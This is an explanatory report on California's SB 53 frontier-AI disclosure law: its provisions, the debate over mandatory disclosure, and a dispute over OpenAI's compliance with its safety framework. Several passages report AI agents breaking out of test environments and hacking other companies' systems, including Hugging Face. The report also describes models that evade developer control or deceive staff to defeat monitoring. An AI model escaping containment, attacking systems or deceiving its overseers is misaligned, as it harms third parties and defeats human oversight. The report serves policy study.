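# Mandatory catastrophic-risk disclosure for frontier AI developers: the arguments and the evidence

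## California's SB 53 and what it makes AI developers disclose

Mandatory catastrophic-risk disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public, a government body or both how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The first such law in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. The European Union has a separate system based on reports to a regulator.

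All these laws concern frontier models, the industry's term for general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current technology, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### What outsiders could see before 2026

Outsiders can learn about a released model without the company's help, because customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own products. A model that only the company's staff use gets none of this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that regulators therefore cannot reliably find out which of these models exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

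Internal versions may also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may have permission to read private code or start training runs. Outsiders cannot say with confidence how large the extra risk is. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls its own description of internal models speculative because outsiders have so little insight into them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues write that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research. Drug makers, by comparison, must file detailed trial protocols with the US Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

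Most of what the public knew came from documents that companies chose to publish. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counts twelve developers that published a safety framework after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. In a safety framework, a company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, commits to testing for them and states what it will do if a model has them. Many developers also published a system card or model card with each release, describing the model and its test results.

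Before SB 53, no American law required AI developers to publish safety frameworks or to follow the ones they published. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry practice, but found that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient to protect the public.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required much more than disclosure. The legislature passed it in 2024, and it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) and cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes SB 1047 in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the later bill dated 11 September 2025. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to adopt safety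 protocols and be able to shut down the whole system. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk and would have had to hire an outside auditor. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and set auditing standards.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

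Newsom then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. It reported in June 2025. Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he rewrote it around the group's recommendations, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

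The July 2025 version of the bill would have required more of developers than the act does. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, *SB 53* (2025), dated 16 July, the committee added annual third-party audits of whether each developer followed its own safety protocol. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

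By September the legislature had removed the audits and replaced the published assessments with confidential summaries. It had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. It had also narrowed the incidents developers must report. The July text included any theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, but the act includes such theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The committee's September analysis describes the changes as a response to "opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. At least one change broadened the bill, by lowering the number of people a risk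 must threaten to count as catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

The working group's three leaders gave the act a guarded welcome. In the signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), they said it "moves us towards" the "trust but verify" principle in their report. The September analysis had noted that the audit requirement deleted from the bill matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

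### Which companies and which risks

The act applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Large frontier developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have additional duties. Kwon and Casper point out that California keeps no register of covered companies, so companies have to work out for themselves whether they qualify.

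A catastrophic risk, in the act's terms, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following:

- given "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
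- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and falls in share value. It also excludes many harms that people associate with AI, such as deepfakes, discrimination and job losses.

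SB 53 requires developers to disclose some information publicly and to report some confidentially to the state.

| What | Who must provide it | To whom | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Everyone, on the company's website | At all times; yearly review; changes within 30 days | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | Everyone, on the company's website | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | Yes, apart from redactions |
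| Transparency report: risk summaries | Large frontier developers | Everyone, on the company's website | At or before release | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | No; the state compiles anonymised yearly reports from 2027 |
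| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | The act requires no publication |

### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
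2. setting and testing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards in the light of those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
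7. protecting unreleased model weights against theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

SB 53 lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to commit to on each. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The bill sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or keep it off the market. A developer can set its own threshold high, choose weak safeguards and still have a framework that covers all ten topics.

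However, the act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the state can seek a penalty from one that breaks its framework. Previously voluntary promises thus become enforceable, but only in the terms the company chose. The law's practical force therefore varies between developers, since a company with precise commitments has more to breach than one with vague commitments. What counts as a breach "remains legally unclear", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and the dispute over OpenAI's compliance with its own framework stems from that uncertainty.

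A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Zhu's study gives some reason to doubt how much readers learn from this. Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified each material change. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the changes on a strict test, which did not count vague mentions, and 30% on a lenient one. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, and no other person coded the documents independently, so the percentages may be somewhat off. Whatever the exact percentages, the law has a weakness, because it requires a developer to explain why it changed its framework but not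 to list what it changed.

### The transparency report

The act requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller company's report contains basic product information: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

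A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. These can go in a system card or model card, so companies that already published thorough cards had little new to write, but they may no longer quietly stop disclosing this information. Anthropic, the only frontier developer on the committee's list of the bill's supporters, told legislators that the requirements would formalise what it and several competitors already did.

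Summaries still leave much to the developer's judgement. The act omits two requirements that were in the July version of the bill. One would have made a developer say how much access its outside testers had before release and what limits it had placed on them. The other would have made a developer publish its reasoning if it released a model despite a catastrophic risk.

The duty to publish applies when a developer releases a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving a model to outside testers does not count as release. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about that particular model.

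### Confidential reports on internal use

The act covers those months separately, by requiring large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must report quarterly unless they notify the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents, and only staff with a "specific need to know" may read them. The legislature's stated reason is that releasing the information could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

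Developers file these summaries and their incident reports through an online portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The public can also report incidents through the portal.

It is unclear how much the state learns from these summaries. Kwon and Casper observe that it receives them without the underlying test data and cannot independently check them. The act also does not define "extensively", the word that determines how much internal use a framework's review procedure must cover. Nor does it specify which changes to a model require a new report between summaries, and companies may change an internal model continuously, with no release date to mark a new version. The act does not prescribe what the summaries must contain, but Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what the model can do, what staff use it for, which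 safeguards apply and who is in charge of them.

### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers of all sizes must report certain incidents. They must report harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, as well as "loss of control" of a model or unauthorised access to model weights if either results in death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. They must report such deception even if it harms no one, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

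A report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use. The developer can amend it as facts emerge. The 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority suited to the emergency within 24 hours. The committee expected that such an authority could respond faster than the Office of Emergency Services.

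The office must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. It can share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, it must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. This report may include the number of incidents but will not identify the companies that had them.

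The definition has already excluded a prominent attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

### False statements, redactions and whistleblowers

Because the state relies on what companies tell it, the act prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

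A company initially decides what to redact from its public documents, and may do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, but SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

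SB 53 also bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to act on the problem, but not to reports to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted in the same way without the report.

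SB 53's whistleblower protections are strong but cover a small group. A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes ordinary engineers who happen to notice a problem, as well as contractors, including the outside testers companies hire to look for dangers. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, though it is less help to someone who sees a danger that breaks no law.

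### The penalty, and proposals for more

Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, on the grounds of a missing or inadequate document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at $500 million, where the fuller duties begin, and 0.01% for a company at $10 billion. Several violations could add up to more, though the act gives no rule for counting them. For a first offence, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million and upwards for the models it covered, but only for actual harm or imminent danger, not for faulty paperwork.

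SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report critical safety incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to report them.

Newsom has since returned to some of the ideas he vetoed. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) on 18 September, directing state agencies to advise on independent checks of frameworks and transparency reports, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of critical safety incidents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, traces part of that list to SB 1047. Earlier that month, Newsom signed two laws that set up a system of state-approved verifiers and registered AI auditors, but neither requires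 developers to be audited, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

The agencies' advice went beyond disclosure. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, they recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training through to deployment, and take the power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has not enacted these recommendations, so California's large developers are still held to safety standards they write themselves.

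## The arguments for and against mandatory disclosure

Supporters of laws like SB 53 argue that developers know things about their models that the public does not, that governments need that knowledge before they write stricter rules, that the state can enforce a promise once a company has published it, and that a duty on all large developers keeps careful companies from losing out to those that disclose nothing. Critics reply that disclosure rarely changes what companies do, and some add that it takes the place of laws that would change their behavior.

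### What developers know and the public does not

The working group that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 made the fullest case for disclosure. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), calls this approach "trust but verify". It argues that developers understand their models better than anyone else, so the state should draw on their expertise and have them publish what they know. But because developers also profit from their models, it argues that outsiders should be able to check what they publish, with the help of independent testers, whistleblowers and incident reports.

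Bommasani and colleagues use the histories of tobacco and oil to show what can happen when companies withhold what they know about their products' harms. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain the science was. Lawsuits eventually made the evidence public. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. In the oil industry, a 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain.

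Neither the tobacco nor the oil history is a clean test of disclosure. The US Surgeon General had publicly linked smoking to lung cancer by 1964, and academic climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's, so the public had much of the science without the companies' help. The public lacked an honest account from the companies, which were casting doubt on published findings. Bommasani and colleagues accept this, and conclude that transparency is insufficient without independent verification. They also say they are not attributing the motives of tobacco and oil companies to AI developers.

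The argument fits frontier AI better than it fits tobacco in one respect, because outside researchers cannot study a model that only its developer's staff use, whereas doctors could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission. The argument would lose most of its force if outsiders could learn as much by testing released models, or if developers knew little about how dangerous their models were. Developers' ignorance is a real difficulty for the argument. Bommasani and colleagues write that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a technology this new, and they want outside testers to add to the evidence as well as check it.

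### Evidence before stricter rules

A government that regulates AI early may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for proof of harm may act too late. Bommasani and colleagues take this "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and propose disclosure as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Disclosure would show legislators whether companies' existing precautions are good enough, and help regulators with few staff decide where to look.

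The Carnegie report of November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, applies this reasoning to SB 53. Scott Singer and colleagues argue that the law, which they call a "critical first step", reduces the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. They want California to follow it with better testing, fuller information on serious incidents and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of them are defending a law that their own ideas shaped. Singer was a lead writer of the California Report, and his co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group and has since joined Anthropic.

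Anthropic had made a similar case in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published while SB 53 was before the legislature. It argued that governments should not yet impose rigid standards, because methods of testing models go out of date within months. Until experts agree on better methods, it said, the largest developers should publish a safety framework and a system card, certify that they follow the framework, and face legal liability if they lie about doing so. Anthropic suggested applying these duties to companies with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Policymakers could then use the disclosures to decide whether they needed stricter rules.

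Some of the California Report's other historical examples support stricter rules from the start. Bommasani and colleagues describe how researchers warned of weak computer security in the 1970s, years before a graduate student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all internet-connected machines within a day in 1988. By the time the internet had become a commercial network, its insecure design was hard to change. This is a reason to regulate the design early, which a disclosure requirement would not have done.

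The report's success stories have the same limitation, because pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts all involve rules about what companies may sell or build. The United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, and the federal road safety agency estimates that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. These examples are good evidence that an industry can thrive under safety rules, but not that disclosure makes products safer.

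The case for gathering evidence first also depends on governments using that evidence. California's experience so far is mixed. Newsom sought advice on stricter rules within a year of signing SB 53, but after attacks by AI agents, including one attack that the act had not required OpenAI to report.

### Binding promises and a common duty

Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking, so an employee who reveals that a company broke its own safety policy may not be protected. Anthropic's proposal would make it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its policy, so existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. Anthropic also argued that a legal duty to disclose would stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful.

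Mandatory disclosure can hold companies to their promises only if someone finds out when they break them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the act contains "no systematic way to verify compliance" and says enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Companies may also promise less once the state can hold them to it, because their lawyers have good reason to replace "we will" with "we may" and SB 53 allows them to.

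The argument for requiring every developer to disclose is that candour would no longer put a company at a competitive disadvantage. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that publishes worrying test results gives journalists, rivals and opposing lawyers something to use against it, and it can avoid this by publishing nothing. Bommasani and colleagues go further and predict a "race to the top", because once companies have to disclose their precautions and outsiders verify them, a company with poor precautions will stand out and attract scrutiny.

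Anthropic would gain from a common duty, since it already published most of this information and some of its competitors published less, though this does not make its argument wrong. But the prediction of a race to the top assumes that customers, investors or officials will reward the safer company. If customers would, it is not obvious why safe companies need a law to make them publicize their safety.

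### Why companies may stay silent without a law

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which companies disclose everything voluntarily. Suppose companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can publish it at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Customers want safety, and value each company at the score they expect it to have.

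If every company stays silent, customers can only assume that each has the average score, which is 50. This undervalues a company with a score of 80, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. Customers now realise that a silent company must score between 0 and 50, and value it at 25. That gives companies between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too.

| Round | Scores of the silent companies | Value customers place on silence | Companies that now publish |
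|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | Those above 25 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Those above 12.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | Those above 6.25 |

Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only companies with a score of zero stay silent. If it stopped earlier, with every company below some score *t* staying silent, customers would value all of those companies at *t*/2, and a company just below *t* could almost double its value by publishing. Customers would therefore assume that a silent company has the worst possible score, and a disclosure law would give them no new information.

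AI developers have not behaved this way. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers did to reduce those risks and 15% for the effects of models after release.

One explanation is that disclosure costs a company more than it gains, as Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) point out in *Targeting Transparency*, a review of research on disclosure policies. If publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points in the model, unravelling stops at 20. Companies below 20 stay silent, and customers value them at 10. A company with a score of 15 would be left with 5 if it published, compared with 10 if it stayed silent.

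Unravelling fails if customers cannot check what companies say. Every company would then claim a score of 100, and customers would ignore the claims and value every company at 50. A company that scored 90 would have no way to prove it. Punishing liars helps only if the expected punishment exceeds the gain from lying. A company with a score of 20 gains 70 points if customers believe it scores 90. If the state catches one liar in ten, the penalty must exceed 700 points to deter that company.

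The model also assumes that customers are the people at risk, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no dealings with the developer. Suppose customers bear 1% of the harm and care only about their own share. The difference between the safest company and the most dangerous one is then worth 1 point to them instead of 100. If publishing costs 1 point, no company publishes, because doing so would raise even the safest company's value by only half a point. If customers bore all the harm, only companies with scores below 2 would stay silent at the same cost.

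Finally, customers may not know whether a silent company has bad results or has never run the tests. A company that expects bad results can avoid having anything to disclose by not running the tests.

A law can make companies publish even when their customers do not care about safety, but it cannot change what customers value. In the last example, the safest company would still be worth only one point more than the most dangerous after both had published. A regulator, insurer, investor or court would have to supply the rest of the reward. A duty to publish also does not make false claims easier to detect. The model therefore supports mandatory disclosure only as part of a system in which someone checks the information and has the power to act on it.

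### Why disclosure laws often fail

Some critics object that disclosure laws cost too much, violate free speech or reveal information that could help attackers. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider object more fundamentally that disclosure laws do not work. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred disclosure requirements in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, on subjects ranging from mortgages to dog breeding. They then reviewed studies of how well such requirements worked and concluded that the requirements "chronically" fail.

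Their explanation begins with legislators, who can pass a disclosure law at little cost to the treasury and show that they have responded to a problem. Companies seldom fight such a law hard because they prefer it to stricter regulation. When the problem persists, legislators add to the list of required disclosures, and the documents grow until few people can use them. Even the warning that American police read to suspects averages 96 words, while one researcher estimates that people can take in fewer than 75.

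A clearer document does not necessarily help, because it competes with all the others for the reader's attention. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) gives the example of a better mortgage form designed by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The form did well in laboratory tests, but borrowers receive it in a stack of at least 50 forms, which no single agency has the authority to shrink.

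Ben-Shahar and Schneider, though critical of mandatory disclosure, accept that the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to become cleaner. A grade is one simple fact, displayed where people choose whether to eat. But a safety framework is long and technical, and a member of the public who reads one cannot avoid the risk it describes.

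Even so, much of this criticism does not apply to SB 53. Ben-Shahar and Schneider aim it at laws that give ordinary people standard information for personal decisions. A safety framework's likely readers are officials, researchers, journalists and rival developers, who have the training to understand it and only a few companies to follow. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that laws need to help expert readers, because consumer watchdogs can get information without them, often by testing products themselves. This is true of household products and partly true of released models, but not of models that never leave the company.

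Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, replied in *Defending Disclosure* that the two authors had ignored successful policies, such as fuel-economy labels, greenhouse gas reporting and the audited accounts of public companies. He also argues that having to report on its performance can lead a company to examine itself and improve, even if nobody reads the report. Orts offers little evidence of how much these policies achieved, and some of his examples are a different kind of disclosure. Tax returns, for instance, go to an authority that can audit them and punish lies, so they are a better argument for confidential reporting with checks than for publishing documents that may go unread.

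### When disclosure works

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil take a position between these two. Their *Full Disclosure* (2007) analyses eighteen transparency policies in the United States and elsewhere, and finds that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive but can work if demanding conditions are met.

Weil and colleagues describe the conditions under which disclosure works as an "action cycle". People must notice the information, understand it and use it in their decisions. The company must then notice the change in their behavior and respond by reducing the risk. If any step is missing, the policy fails. Companies sometimes respond before the public does, as when some chemical companies cut their pollution because they would soon have to report it. Organizations can also respond in harmful ways. A hospital that must publish some of its safety results may turn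 away high-risk patients or neglect whatever it does not have to report.

This account answers Ben-Shahar and Schneider by explaining why restaurant grades succeed and mortgage forms fail, but it is less reassuring about AI. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for other tools when experts have not agreed on how to measure a risk, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to run the system. Experts have not agreed on how to measure the risks of frontier AI, and the other two conditions may well apply too. Anthropic treats the lack of settled tests as a reason to choose disclosure over fixed standards, but for Weil and colleagues it is a reason to doubt that disclosure will work.

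The disagreement is partly about who disclosure is for. Weil and colleagues have in mind standard figures that let people compare products, and no such figure yet exists for catastrophic risk. Experts trying to develop one could still learn from companies' detailed descriptions of their tests. Disclosure may therefore help researchers and governments work out what good safety practice is well before it helps anyone compare developers, and supporters who promise both claim too much.

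Mandatory disclosure may also take a long time to work. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, a 2023 essay on AI, Graham recalls that America's financial reporting laws of 1933 and 1934 at first left out railroads and banks and did not standardise companies' reports. The laws improved over decades, as investors, accountants and auditors came to depend on them and crises led Congress to strengthen them. Graham expects AI disclosure to require similar patience. But Bommasani and colleagues, writing about seat belts, warn that society has only a fraction of the time for AI that it had for cars.

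### Three gaps in AI disclosure laws

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They focus on training data, particularly AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of the data behind their models. Several of them, including Bommasani, also worked on the California Report, so these are critics who want disclosure to succeed. They identify three fallacies, each a failure to notice a gap between a law and its purpose.

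The specification gap arises when the information a law requires cannot achieve the law's goal. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained a model on their personal data would need a way to search the data, but AB 2013 requires only a general summary. SB 53 has a similar gap if its purpose is to show how dangerous a model is, because the public receives the company's summary of its own assessment without the underlying results. The gap is smaller if the purpose is to show what the company has promised to do.

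Weak enforcement can leave a gap between what a law requires and what companies disclose. Nutrition labels, which AI policymakers often cite as a model, illustrate the risk of unchecked disclosure. The US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. California's AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it, and penalties under the state's unfair competition law are capped at $2,500 per violation. SB 53 is stronger on both points, but it still lacks the routine checks that ARI found missing.

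The impact gap remains even when the information is accurate, because companies can comply without becoming safer. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could likewise protect itself by attaching broad warnings to every model. Shen and colleagues also note that consumers cannot put pressure on companies if every product has the same fault. They recommend that each disclosure law have one clear goal, set a standard format, and support the journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can interpret the results. SB 53 does not set a standard format for safety frameworks, which makes the frameworks harder to compare.

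### Whether disclosure displaces stronger rules

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that a disclosure law can do harm by making legislators feel they have dealt with a problem. They point to mortgage lenders, who had been subject to disclosure rules since 1968. When reckless lending contributed to a financial crisis four decades later, many reformers still put better disclosure at the centre of their plans. Orts, who disagrees with them about much else, accepts that disclosure is often a political compromise that leaves more effective policies unconsidered.

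The California Report contains one of the better examples of a disclosure requirement displacing stronger measures, as the industry wanted, although the report uses it to argue for transparency. The first federal regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the weaker federal rules then preempted states' attempts to do more.

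SB 53's history is harder to interpret. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 when the legislature took up the new bill, so the realistic alternative may have been no law at all. But the legislature could have kept the third-party audits that it removed from SB 53. California politicians' interest in stricter rules did not fade after SB 53 passed, as state agencies' proposals for baseline standards show, which suggests that disclosure had not satisfied them. If the legislature refused to act on those proposals, however, that would support the critics' argument.

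The tobacco precedent is more worrying for a federal law than for a state law like California's. ARI considers SB 53 too weak to serve as a federal standard, whatever its merits as a state law. A state that passes a weak law can strengthen it later, and other states can pass stronger laws in the meantime. If Congress copied SB 53 and also preempted state laws, no state could add the audits and safety standards that California left out.

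## Holding OpenAI to its own published safety framework

Supporters of SB 53 argue that publishing a safety framework makes its promises enforceable. If so, the state should be able to penalise a company that breaks them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI of breaking such promises in 2026. Neither accusation has led to a publicly known penalty, and both depend on how one reads documents that OpenAI wrote.

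### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, carry out entire cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

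A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what a model at each level can do, what harm could follow and which safeguards OpenAI requires. At the "high" level for cybersecurity, it requires protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. This means protection against the model itself, which might deceive staff or sabotage research, rather than against criminals who misuse it.

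The harm column describes how a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI takes that phrase to mean that the safeguards, too, are required only for models with long-range autonomy, while the Midas Project holds that the "high" rating alone was enough to require them.

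In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in tests, that the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed, and that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

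In the system card, OpenAI also acknowledges that it was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safety of internal use. On the reading that the requirement applied, OpenAI probably had not met it. The company also acknowledges that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Government testers reported that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks. That does not prove long-range autonomy as the framework defines it, but it makes OpenAI's conclusion harder to take on trust.

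The Midas Project's reading seems more natural. The framework already calls elsewhere for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches "high" in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity entry would therefore add little. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, though, because it matches the safeguard to the harm listed beside it.

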